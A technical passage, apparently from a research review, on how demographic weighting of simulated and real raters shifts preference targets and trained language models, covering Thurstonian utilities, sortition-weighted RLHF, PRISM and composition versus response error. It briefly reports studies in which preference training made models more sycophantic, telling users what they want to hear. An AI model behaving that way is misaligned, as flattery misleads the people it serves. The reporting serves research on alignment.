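In the earlier example of 100 personas, post-stratification moved 15 points of weight, and support ranged from 30% to 90%. The shift could therefore be at most 0.15 × 0.6, or 9 points, and it was actually 8. In the three-country example, switching from population weights to equal weights could move the share by at most about 18 points, and it moved by 14.

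A second limit uses the effective sample size. Because the changes in weight add up to zero, the shift also equals

$$p' - p = \sum_g w_g\left(\frac{w'_g}{w_g} - 1\right)(p_g - p)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this can't exceed the spread of the weight ratios times the spread of support between cells. If the $n$ respondents started with equal weights, that gives

$$|p' - p| \le s\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{n_{\text{eff}}} - 1}$$

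where $s$ is the standard deviation of support between cells. For the 100 personas the limit is 8.2 points, very close to the true 8. For the million Korean personas, post-stratification left an effective sample size of about 997,900. If support for an outcome varied between their cells with a standard deviation of 15 points, correcting the mix of sex, age and province could move the share by at most 0.7 points. Changing the constituency is usually a much bigger step than correcting a decent sample of it.

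### Only contested choices can reverse

A weighted average can't fall outside the range of the numbers that go into it. If more than half of every cell chooses $o_1$, no weights on those cells can produce a majority for $o_2$. Weights on different cells still might. For example, if every state has a majority for $o_1$ but men and women disagree, weighting by sex might reverse the choice even though weighting by state can't.

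Where cells disagree, modest changes in their weights can reverse which option is preferred. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans choose $o_1$. With the even party weights of the American assembly, 55% choose $o_1$ overall. With 40% Democrats and 60% Republicans, the share is 50%. With 35% and 65%, it is 47.5%, so a model trained on the result should now prefer $o_2$, even though nobody has changed their mind.

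For two cells with support $p_1$ and $p_2$, the tie comes when the first cell's weight is

$$w^* = \frac{0.5 - p_2}{p_1 - p_2}$$

which is 40% here. This number is more useful than a list of shares, since a critic who thinks that the weight should be 45% can see at once that the order would survive. If $w^*$ falls below 0 or above 1, the two cells agree and there is nothing to dispute about the order.

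### From shares to utilities

Weights can also change a target utility without reversing anything, because the Thurstonian model turns shares into distances. If the combined variance of the two outcomes is 1, the difference in utility that reproduces a share exactly is

$$\Delta = \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, call this the "perfect-fit distance". The party example's shares of 55%, 50% and 47.5% correspond to differences of 0.13, 0 and −0.06.

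The conversion stretches the ends of the scale. One extra point of share adds about $0.01/\varphi(\Delta)$ to the utility difference, where $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve:

| Share for $o_1$ | Utility difference | Value of one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.025 |
| 70% | 0.52 | 0.029 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.036 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.057 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 0.097 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 0.38 |

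A one-point change in share therefore moves the utility difference about four times as much near 95% as near 50%, so small dissenting groups can have a surprisingly large effect on measured strength. Suppose 99% of people outside a small group choose $o_1$, but only 20% of the group do. If the group has 2% of the weight, the overall share choosing $o_1$ is 97.4% and the utility difference is 1.95. If it has 6%, the share is 94.3% and the difference is 1.58. The extra four points of weight lower the share by about 3 points and the utility difference by 0.37. Near an even split, the same 3-point drop would lower the difference by only 0.08. Leaving the group out would raise the difference to 2.33.

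The shift hardly matters if a developer uses the target only to pick the preferred outcome of the pair. A model trained on the shares would choose the unpopular outcome 2.6% of the time in one case and 5.7% in the other, a real but small difference. The shift matters more if someone uses the utilities to work out trade-offs, such as how many lives in one country count as much as one in another, because trade-offs depend on the distances between utilities as well as their order. A simulation that compresses or exaggerates group differences would also distort those distances most near a consensus.

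### When the fit overrides the cells

The rule that weights can't reverse an agreed choice applies to preference shares. A fitted ranking must place every outcome on a single scale, and fitting a stronger preference on one pair can reverse a narrow majority on another. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this can happen with a large class of models, including the version of Thurstone's model in which every outcome has the same variance. Even when the majorities on every pair agree with a single ranking, the best fit may be a different one.

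Changing the weights can reverse the fitted order of two outcomes even when the cells agree about that pair. Suppose there are three outcomes, a, b and c, and two cells. In both cells, 55% prefer a to b and 90% prefer b to c. The cells differ only over a and c, with 60% of the first cell and 90% of the second preferring a. With equal variances and the same number of answers on each pair, the fit ranks a above b if the first cell has less than about 29% of the weight, and b above a if it has more. Giving the first cell more weight lowers a's support against c, which lowers a's fitted utility relative to both b and c.

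A stricter condition makes agreement among the cells safe. Noothigattu and colleagues show that if a beats b directly and also does better than b against every other outcome, the fit won't place a below b. When every cell meets that condition on the same set of questions, any weighted mixture of the cells meets it too, so changing the weights can't make the fit place a below b.

It is hard to guess how often such reversals would occur in practice. Mazeika and colleagues give each outcome its own variance, a case the theorems don't cover. This would let the utility model fit the example without reversing a and b, though with hundreds of outcomes it has less freedom to do so. They also train on the shares, so the language model's training target would still be 55% for a over b, whatever ranking someone fitted afterwards. A developer should probably check both the shares and the fitted order.

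### Six votes at a time

All of this treats the shares as known, but each share in the American assembly came from only six votes. When true support is 50%, the standard error of a six-vote share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{6}} \approx 0.20$$

or 20 points, and the chance of a three-three tie is 31%. In the party example with even weights, where true support is 55%, the assembly gives $o_1$ a majority only 44% of the time. It ties in 30% of cases and favours the wrong outcome in 26%.

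The weights also vary between assemblies. A group that makes up 13% of the population, roughly the share of Americans who are Black, has no member in 43% of the assemblies ($0.87^6$). In another 39% it has one member, with 17% of the votes, and in the other 18% it has a third or more of the votes. Its average weight is still 13%.

These errors tend to average out because each question gets six new citizens. The cross-entropy loss is linear in the share, so its average over many noisy assemblies is lowest at the true share, and random errors on similar questions cancel during training. This wouldn't have worked if the researchers had trained on each assembly's winner. With ties broken at random, true support of 55% would have become an average target of 59%, and 80% would have become 94%.

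Each of the 373 outcomes also appears in about 68 questions, so about 410 votes help determine its utility. If the other outcomes' utilities were known and close to its own, those votes would reduce the standard error of its utility from about 0.5, for one question, to about 0.06.

A wrong weight does not cancel in this way. Suppose that the right party weights were 40 and 60, and that the assembly used 50 and 50. An outcome that divides the parties 80 to 30 would be 5 points too popular on average, and roughly so in every comparison with outcomes that divide the parties in the same way as its original rival. Hou and Wang write the expected squared error of an average of $M$ independent simulated answers as

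$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M} + b^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one answer and $b$ is the systematic error. With six votes, the noise term is 0.042 and a 5-point error adds only 0.0025. The two terms are equal at 100 votes, and at 410 the systematic error is four times as large as the noise. More simulation makes the result look better than it is. In Hou and Wang's example, the true share is 45% and the simulation's is 50%. A nominal 95% interval contains the truth 81.4% of the time with 100 simulated answers and 10.9% of the time with 1,000.

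Reusing the same personas would turn noise into a wrong weight. If six citizens drawn once had answered all 12,746 questions, any group absent from the six would have had a weight of zero throughout. Asking the same personas again doesn't solve this. For $K$ personas who each answer a question $r$ times, Hou and Wang give the variance of the average as

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(A + \frac{B}{r}\right)$$

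where $A$ is the variance between personas and $B$ is the variance within one persona's answers. If each Democrat has an 80% chance of choosing $o_1$ and each Republican a 30% chance, $A$ is 0.0625 with even odds of either party. Six personas who answered forever would still leave a standard error of 10 points. Drawing a new census profile for every vote, as Mazeika and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

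The retrained model agreed with 90.6% of the assembly's majorities. If support for the favoured outcome had been 75% on every question, even a model that always picked that outcome would have matched only about 90% of the majorities, because six votes sometimes tie or go the wrong way. A large share of the questions must therefore have been fairly lopsided among the simulated citizens. Party weights could have reversed the majority on only some of the rest, although they could have changed the measured strength of support on many more.

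### Refitting under several weightings

The limits above are worst cases. A developer can see what effect a particular choice of weights had by refitting the target under several defensible weightings and comparing the rankings. This requires no new simulation if the developer stored each vote with the profile used to generate it.

Six votes are too few to reweight one question at a time, since about 3% of assemblies contain only one party. The developer can instead give each vote its own weight $w_k$ in a single fit:

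$$\max_{\mu,\sigma}\ \sum_k w_k \log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{chosen}(k)} - \mu_{\text{rejected}(k)}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{chosen}(k)} + \sigma^2_{\text{rejected}(k)}}}\right)$$

Each term is the log probability of the choice respondent $k$ made. Every version of the fit uses the same votes, so the versions share most of their random error, and the differences between them come mainly from the weights.

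The most informative result to report is which pairs of outcomes keep their order under every weighting. For the other pairs, the developer can give the weight at which the order changes. Resampling the votes and repeating the fits would show which reversals are too small to distinguish from chance. A pair separated by 0.02 units may change places under a new draw of the same citizens, so attributing the reversal to the weights would be misleading. Changes in the distances between outcomes are also worth reporting because they matter for near-consensus choices.

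Developers should choose carefully which weightings to compare, because a long enough list can make any result look fragile. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants and separated the main weights from the doubtful ones. One set balances age and education and leaves an effective sample of about 1,800. Another adds industry, which lowers it to about 1,300. Zou put weights that also relied on guesses about how adoption differs by income and employment in a separate robustness comparison, because they required a strong assumption. Zou did not weight to the general adult population, because the survey was about users. For a target utility, weighting to all adults instead of users would change who counts. A developer should report that change separately from technical variants such as raking with or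 without education, because disagreement over who counts is not measurement error.

Changing the weights can leave the ranking of models unchanged but alter their distance from the human result. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared people and language models on affordable housing, mainly by measuring the difference between homeowners' and renters' responses. With equal weights on the groups, the human difference was −0.285, and that of Qwen, the closest model, was −0.242. Weighting the groups by their actual numbers in the human sample changed these figures to −0.298 and −0.185. Qwen was still the closest model, but its distance from the human result more than doubled.

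No published study appears to refit a language model's target utility under different population weights. *Utility Engineering* uses only one weighting. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* compares models trained on different selections and weightings of real raters, but it reports how often one model beats another rather than a ranking of outcomes.

The nearest published comparison concerns opinions. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated demographic groups in 131 countries to predict how each public would answer survey questions, covering 28,763 combinations of country and question. They combined the same simulated answers in three ways, weighting groups by population, equally, or in a way meant to favour small groups. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between predicted and real answers, which is 0 when the two distributions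 are identical. Across the four models that simulated the answers, the distance was 0.275 to 0.288 with population weights and 0.0015 to 0.008 lower with equal weights.

The similar distances are weaker evidence than they seem that the choice of weights matters little, because two predictions can be equally far from the truth on opposite sides of it. The third weighting was also very close to equal weighting, which would explain why the two gave almost identical results. It gives each group a weight proportional to one minus its population share, so with twenty groups, a group with 15% of the population would get 4.5% of the weight and a group with 1% would get 5.2%.

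Equal weights did slightly better overall. Wu and colleagues suggest this was partly because the simulation was less accurate for groups with larger weights. A developer shouldn't take the result as a reason to count large groups less, since it reflects the quality of the simulation more than whose preferences matter.

### An illustration with the death penalty

Real survey figures give some idea of how large the shift could be, although they come from opinion questions rather than forced choices between outcomes. The death penalty is a useful example because Americans are closely divided on it and the parties disagree. *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level* (Jones, 2026) reports that 49% of adults in Gallup's latest poll favoured it for convicted murderers. *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution* (Miller, 2026) adds that 45% were opposed,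 and that support was 28% among Democrats and 73% among Republicans.

A forced choice has no room for the 6% who gave neither answer. If they were equally common in both parties, support among people with a view was about 30% for Democrats, 78% for Republicans and 52% nationally. With leaners included, Democrats outnumber Republicans by 47% to 42% in the Gallup figures from KGUN 9. Three weightings then produce these targets:

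| Weighting | Share for the death penalty | Utility difference |
|---|---|---|
| Even party odds, as in the assembly | 53.7% | 0.09 |
| Parties including leaners, 47 to 42 | 52.4% | 0.06 |
| Gallup's national result, including independents | 52.1% | 0.05 |

The second row assumes that leaners think like other members of their party. The order is the same under all three weightings, and in a population of only Democrats and Republicans it would reverse if Democrats made up more than 58% of it. But the whole range is 1.6 points, which is less than the sampling error of a poll of 1,200 people, so the poll can't show which side is ahead.

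How the undecided are treated matters as much as the party weights. If the 6% all counted against the death penalty, the first row would be 50.5% and the second 49.2%, so switching between two reasonable party weightings would reverse the preference.

Using a different survey changes the result much more. In *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*, Cerda (2026) reports that a Pew Research Center survey of 3,554 adults in July found 66% in favour and 32% opposed. Gallup's interviews began on October 1, the day after Tennessee tried and failed to execute Christa Pike. That may explain some of the gap, but probably not much, since Gallup's figure had been only three points higher a year earlier. Differences in question wording and in how each organisation reaches people could also contribute.

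Among people with a view, Pew's result is 67%, which corresponds to a utility difference of 0.45. Checking simulated answers against Pew's survey instead of Gallup's would therefore raise a developer's target by 0.40 units, while the choice among the three weightings moves it by 0.04.

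## What happens when a model is trained on reweighted preferences?

Reweighting preferences changes the training target by simple arithmetic, but the trained model may match that target only loosely. Several recent experiments changed the mix of people behind a model's training data and then tested the resulting model. They used real people's judgments, so they can test the weighting separately from the accuracy of a simulation.

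### Copying the missing annotators

The simplest way to give a group more weight in training is to copy its data. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tried this on programs that flag offensive tweets. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), calculates a post-stratification weight for each type of annotator, rescales the weights, rounds them to whole numbers, and repeats each annotation that many times.

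The researchers invented a population so that they would know its views. They took 3,000 tweets, each with 12 real yes-or-no labels for whether it was offensive. They assumed that half of all people are less likely to call a tweet offensive than those labels suggest (the "tolerant" half) and half are more likely (the "sensitive" half), by 5 to 30 percentage points. Their skewed pool had six tolerant annotators and three sensitive ones for every tweet. Sensitive people are half the population but a third of the pool, so their weight is 1.5, while tolerant people's weight is 0.75. The first weight is twice the second, so the researchers used each sensitive annotator's label twice and each tolerant annotator's label once.

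They trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used for classification, on each version of the data and compared its predicted probability that a tweet was offensive with the share of the original annotators who had said so. With the skewed pool, the average error grew as the two types of annotator moved further apart. With the copied labels, it stayed about as low as with a representative pool. Accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts hardly depended on the pool. The improvement in probabilities is the more relevant result because a target utility is fitted to shares.

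Copying didn't help with hate speech. When the two types differed moderately, the representative pool produced the largest errors. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech, which made up only 17% of the labels.

The benchmark may also be at fault. If none of the original annotators called a tweet hateful, the tolerant half of the invented population can't go below 0%, but the sensitive half might rise to 20%, making the population's true share 10%. The skewed pool's share is 6.7%, which is closer to the 0% that the researchers used as the correct answer. On tweets like this, a model scores better by misrepresenting the population. Eckman and colleagues saw signs that copying helped with hate speech too on tweets that had divided the original annotators almost evenly, where this problem can't occur.

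The test conditions were also favourable, because the two types accounted for all the systematic disagreement and the researchers knew each annotator's type.

### A fair lottery over panels

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, by Suvadip Sana, Jinzhou Wu and Martin Wells, applies weighting to chatbots. It takes its weights from the method many citizens' assemblies use to choose their members.

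The organisers of a citizens' assembly invite thousands of people at random, but typically only 2% to 5% accept, and graduates accept more often than others. The organisers use quotas to correct the mix. Usually a vast number of panels would satisfy the quotas, and the rule for choosing among them determines each volunteer's chance of a place. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, found that an earlier rule almost never picked some volunteers. In one assembly with 1,727 volunteers for 110 places, an equal lottery would have given each volunteer a 6.4% chance, but the earlier rule gave at least one of them a chance of 0.03% or less.

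Their alternative, LEXIMIN, selects a whole panel by lottery. The fairest lottery makes the lowest chance any volunteer has of being selected as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. A program starts with a few panels that meet the quotas and finds the fairest probability of drawing each one. It then adds another panel that would make the lottery fairer and recalculates, repeating this until no panel would help. In the same assembly, the lowest chance rose to 2.6%.

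Suppose seven people volunteer for a panel of two, which must have one young and one old member, and one graduate and one non-graduate. The volunteers are three young graduates, two old graduates, a young non-graduate and an old non-graduate. Every valid panel pairs a young graduate with the old non-graduate, or an old graduate with the young non-graduate. If the lottery picks a young graduate with probability $q$, each of the three has a chance of $q/3$, and each old graduate has a chance of $(1-q)/2$. The lower of the two is as high as possible when they are equal, at $q = 0.6$:

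| Volunteers | Number | Chance of selection for each | Group's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young graduates | 3 | 0.2 | 30% |
| Old graduates | 2 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Young non-graduate | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Old non-graduate | 1 | 0.6 | 30% |

The chances can also serve as weights for all seven volunteers. The old non-graduate then counts three times as much as any graduate. If the five graduates prefer one answer and the other two prefer another, the graduates' answer has 71% support in a plain count and 50% in the weighted one.

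Both totals now match the quotas, but nobody looked up how many young people in the population are graduates. The 30% for young graduates comes from the makeup of the pool and the fairness rule. Raking the same seven people would give 27.5%. The lottery's weights are designed to be fair to volunteers and may not match how traits combine in the population.

### One panel, or everyone reweighted

Sana and colleagues ran this lottery on the people who rated chatbots for the PRISM project, 1,394 of whom gave usable ratings. The target population was US adults, but only 230 of the raters belonged to PRISM's census-matched American sample. A follow-up study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), describes the original participants as skewed towards white, Western and English-speaking people.

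The quotas covered ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category had to come within a tenth of its US share, so a group that makes up 13% of Americans had to fill between 17 and 20 of the 145 places. A larger panel would have been impossible with this pool. There was no quota for country, so people in other countries could count toward the US shares, and only 56 of the 145 members took part from the United States.

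The researchers trained Llama models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the answer a rater preferred more likely and the rejected answer less likely, relative to the original model. One treatment used only the ratings of a single panel $S$ drawn by the lottery. The other used everyone's ratings and weighted each rater by their chance of selection, $\pi_i$. If $L_i$ is the average loss over rater $i$'s comparisons and $k$ is the panel size, the two losses are

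$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{panel}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} L_i, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} \pi_i L_i$$

Rater $i$ is on the panel with probability $\pi_i$, so the first loss, averaged over the panels the lottery might draw, equals the second. Before weighting, both losses count each rater equally, however many comparisons that rater made. The unweighted baseline counts each comparison equally, so raters who made more comparisons count for more. Comparing the baseline with the weighted treatment therefore tests the combined effect of adding the weights and switching to counting raters equally.

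For a yardstick, the researchers took the 75 principles of Collective Constitutional AI, which American adults had proposed and voted on. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to each question five times, for 15,000 rankings in all. In the table, first place earns 4 points and last place earns none. The results are for the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the number of passes follows from the equal length of every training run:

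| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Approximate passes through the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Everyone, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | none | none | none | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the panel's model beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time (95% interval 60.2% to 63.4%) and the American sample's model 57.6% of the time (56.1% to 59.2%). The weighted model beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time (50.6% to 53.4%). The ranking was the same for models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The advantage of weighting grew with model size, from 0.04 points to 0.08.

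Weighting a fixed set of raters therefore had a very small effect, and this is the closest match to what a developer would do with simulated answers. The longer of two answers won 53.7% of the time, a larger advantage than weighting gave.

The panel's much larger advantage probably has little to do with representation. On average over panels, the lottery and the weights are designed to produce the same mix of people, yet the panel model beat the weighted model by about six times as much as the weighted model beat the unweighted one. The lottery may instead have happened to draw good raters. Choosing different raters also changed the training conversations, because PRISM participants wrote their own prompts.

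Repetition could also explain the result, because the three preference-trained groups of scores are ordered by how often the model saw each comparison. Sana and colleagues partly addressed this by shortening training on the two small datasets so that the model's parameters moved about as far as they did with the full pool. The order stayed the same, but the model still saw each of the panel's comparisons about 12 times. A random panel of 145 raters would have been a better control, but they don't report one.

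The intervals leave out much of the uncertainty. They cover variation in the questions and rankings but not in the panel, and the main results come from a single draw of the lottery. Six methods of summarising the rankings largely agree, but all use the same answers and judge.

### A yardstick made of agreement

Even a reliable difference on this yardstick would say little about whether the right groups had gained influence. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they chose the principles. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, and they couldn't set a quota for race because the survey company didn't track it. Moderators cut the participants' 1,127 statements to 275. The researchers then sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and scored each statement $s$ by

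$$\text{GAC}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group A}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group B})$$

Only statements with a group-aware consensus (GAC) score of at least 0.723 were kept. A statement supported by 95% of one group and 50% of the other scores 0.475 (0.95 × 0.50) and is dropped, even if one group is so large that most participants agree with it.

Neither probability can exceed 1, so at least 72.3% of each group supported every statement that survived, and no weighting of the two groups could have reversed the result for any of them. This is a sensible way to write rules for a chatbot that everyone will use. But the selection removed the questions that divide the two sides, where the harm from overweighting one side in a pool of raters would mainly appear.

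The scores support this doubt. If the test mainly measured American opinion, the American sample should have had an advantage over a panel made up mostly of people in other countries, but it lost. The judge may have been rewarding qualities that most people want from a chatbot, such as clear and honest answers. The models started with no training in conversation, so they had plenty of room to improve in these ways.

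Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another, in the same way, on principles written by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The public version showed less social bias on a standard test and did equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. Few people would dispute that less bias is an improvement, but attributing it to the public's representativeness is harder. The two lists also differed in content and wording, and a good list from a skewed group might have done as well.

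An alternative is to ask people directly. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later to compare models without knowing which was which. The participants preferred a model trained on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings to the ordinary Llama. Further adapting the model to each participant's own ratings added surprisingly little. If people barely notice when a model shifts towards their own preferences, they may not notice a moderate change in demographic weights either.

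The training also made the models wordier and more *sycophantic*, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Kirk and colleagues warn that people reward such traits in short tests despite possible long-term harm, so a model may not have improved even if the people represented approve of it.

### One group at a time

Training a separate model on each group is like giving that group all the weight, so it shows roughly how far changing the mix could move a model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,095 people from the United States and Germany. Because everyone rated chatbot answers from the same collection of 1,761, all on gender-related topics, the study largely avoids PRISM's problem with prompts. The researchers used equal numbers of ratings from each group they compared and repeated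 the training on seven models.

Models trained on women's ratings produced answers 3.5 points less toxic than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white people's ratings scored about 5 points higher than those trained on Black people's. The method of handling disagreement among raters mattered more. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, while training on only the majority's rating for each answer reduced it by 16. That 8-point difference is more than twice the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings.

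Ali and colleagues describe the higher scores as improvements, but the scores came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers had checked against human experts. Black participants had rated the original answers much higher for emotional awareness than white participants had. A low score for the model trained on Black participants' ratings could mean that its answers are less emotionally aware, or that GPT-4o-mini's ratings of awareness are closer to white participants' ratings. Most people would presumably want a lower toxicity score, though the same doubt applies to what counts as toxic.

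The same amount of data can also move a model further toward some groups than others. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, trained four models on the most common survey answers of 13 American groups. The groups being compared, such as Democrats and Republicans, had the same questions and the same number of training examples. On questions that divided the groups, the models chose the target group's answer 29.1% of the time before DPO and 40.6% after. But the models matched Democrats better than Republicans to begin with, and their match with Democrats also improved more, so the gap between the parties roughly doubled. The match with women improved about three times as much as the match with men. If this also happens when one model learns from a mixture, equal weights in the data won't give groups equal influence on the result.

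The training also changed behaviour that the surveys hadn't covered. Zhao and colleagues showed the models posts by people whom an online forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong. Models trained on Republicans' answers affirmed the posters less than the original models did, and most of those trained on Democrats' answers affirmed them more. The researchers decline to call either change better or worse, because that would assume the original model had been right. They trained each version only once, so some of the differences between groups may be due to chance.

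### What carries over to simulated respondents

These experiments give good evidence that a model's behavior depends on whose judgments it is trained on, and weaker evidence about how much changing the weights would alter that behavior. Reweighting should also affect models trained on simulated answers, since training works the same way on recorded and invented votes. It may not bring the same benefits, though, because giving a simulated group more weight increases the influence of another model's prediction of what the group would say.

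*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing the difference. It used language models to turn people's answers to a values survey into example conversations, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. It then trained a separate model for each of five countries and compared the model's choices with the country's scores in an unrelated study of middle managers. Training cut the average error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). In a smaller test for India, language models wrote two sets of examples of equal size. The set based on real survey answers cut the error by 18.1%, while the set based only on varied, invented personas cut it by 7.0%.

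The countries' models also differed from each other much less than the countries did. DPO preserved only about 18% of the variation between the real profiles, while fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone preserved 30%. A developer who moved weight from one country to another might therefore change the target substantially but the model only slightly.

The training method can also exaggerate a change of weights. Suppose many people compare the same two answers, and a weighted share $p$ of them prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. The DPO loss is lowest when

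$$\frac{P_\theta(y_1)}{P_\theta(y_2)} = \frac{P_0(y_1)}{P_0(y_2)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $P_0$ is the original model's probability, $P_\theta$ is the trained model's, and $\beta$ controls how closely the trained model must stay to the original. Sana and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, which raises the odds to the tenth power. If the original model gave the two answers equal probability, 55% support would make the trained model choose $y_1$ over $y_2$ 88% of the time, and 45% support would reduce this to 12%. Real training usually stops well short of this minimum. The cross-entropy loss that Mazeika and colleagues used with their simulated assembly aims at 55% and 45% themselves, so the same reweighting should have a milder effect there.

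Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object more generally that conventional methods often favour widely held opinions. Their method infers from the raters' comparisons which mixes of opinion they could hold, then trains the model in proportion to those opinions. It may suit datasets with no demographic information, but it represents only the people who answered, so it can't correct for those who didn't.

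Simulation does make some things easier. A developer who can generate more personas doesn't need a lottery to select respondents. Personas also have no reason to misstate their traits to improve their chances of being selected, as volunteers may; *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) cites two papers on this problem. Most importantly, every simulated respondent can answer the same questions, so a developer can change the weights without changing the topics.

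Community Alignment, a dataset of real ratings, allows something similar because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). Researchers could train one model on the unweighted ratings, one on census-weighted ratings, and others with the same weights shuffled at random among the raters. If the census-weighted model differed no more from the unweighted model than the shuffled versions did, the demographic mix would not explain the difference.

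Using simulated judges to score such a test would be risky. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their returning participants. GPT-4o ranked the models in broadly the same order as the real participants had, but it predicted individual judgments far less well than people's own repeated choices did. Members of the target population would need to compare the models themselves, including on questions they disagree about.

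## What can weighting not repair?

Weighting can't add people the sampling frame leaves out, such as the teenagers missing from the Korean persona set. It also can't correct simulated answers that are wrong.

### Two errors that can cancel

Hou and Wang separate what weighting can fix from what it can't with a short piece of algebra. Let $W_g$ be cell $g$'s share of the real population and $h_g$ the share of real people in it who choose $o_1$. Let $w_g$ and $p_g$ be the same two quantities for the simulated respondents. The total error is the simulated share for $o_1$ minus the real one. Adding and subtracting $\sum_g W_g p_g$, the result the simulated respondents would give with correct weights, splits the error in two:

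$$\sum_g w_g p_g - \sum_g W_g h_g = \sum_g (w_g - W_g)\,p_g + \sum_g W_g\,(p_g - h_g)$$

The first sum on the right is the *composition error*, which arises because the personas are in the wrong proportions. The second is the *response error*, which arises because the personas in a cell answer differently from the real people in it. Correct weights make the first sum zero but don't change the second, which doesn't contain $w_g$.

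In Hou and Wang's example, the population has two equal groups, and the simulation gets both the proportions and the answers wrong:

| | Group A's share | Group B's share | Support in A | Support in B | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real population | 50% | 50% | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Simulation, unweighted | 70% | 30% | 40% | 80% | 52% |
| Simulation, correctly weighted | 50% | 50% | 40% | 80% | 60% |

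The unweighted simulation overstates support by only 2 points because two larger errors nearly cancel. It has too many people from group A, where support is lower, and this composition error is −8 points. Simulated support is also 10 points too high in both groups, so the response error is +10 points. Correcting the weights removes only the composition error, and the simulation then overstates support by 10 points. By the Thurstonian formula, with a combined variance of 1, the utility difference rises from 0.05 to 0.25 when it should be zero. A model trained on the reweighted share would learn a preference that the public doesn't have.

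The correct weights are still better to use, since the unweighted result was close only by luck. But a developer who judges weights by whether they bring the total closer to a known figure could easily reject good ones. When the composition error and the response error have opposite signs, removing the composition error makes the total less accurate unless that error was at least twice as large as the response error.

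Response error can be measured only by comparing the simulated answers with real people's answers. Hou and Wang point out that two human populations can have identical demographics and different opinions, so a census table and a set of simulated answers are consistent with both.

### What raking has achieved in practice

Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, simulated six surveys from the United States, Britain and Germany, with up to 500 personas each. Five of the questions asked people to tick all the options that applied, and the German one let them choose at most two. The error score is the average gap between the simulated and real percentages for an option. Raking the personas to their demographic targets raised the error slightly, from 17.56 to 17.71 points. When each persona gave a probability for every option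 instead of ticking some, raking lowered the error from 10.64 to 10.60 points.

Raking had little composition error to remove, because no demographic category was more than 5.4 points from its target. A badly skewed sample would gain more from it. But the result is probably typical of persona sets that start from official statistics, where the demographic mix is roughly right and most of the error is in the answers.

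A Korean test gave a similar result. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave policy questions from national surveys to 640 of the Nemotron personas. They deliberately made the sample unrepresentative, with equal numbers from each combination of sex, age, education and region. On the four environmental questions, reweighting the sample to match the survey's respondents reduced the average gap between simulated and real groups only from 25.0 points to 24.2.

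Weighting cannot recover an answer that real people give but no persona gives. In Doudkin's simulations, two of five models produced no American who had visited an emergency room, although 22.1% of the real respondents had. Two of three models produced no German who named immigration as an important issue, although 23% of real Germans did. In the three surveys where personas and respondents came from the same population, no persona ticked 66 of the 128 options, counting each model separately. Asking for probabilities left no option empty, so a developer can avoid part of this problem by changing how the question is asked.

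In a forced choice between two outcomes, the equivalent fault is a cell in which everyone picks the same outcome. If every cell is unanimous for the same outcome, that outcome's share is 100% under any weights, and only an infinite utility difference would reproduce that share exactly.

### Groups that differ too little or too much

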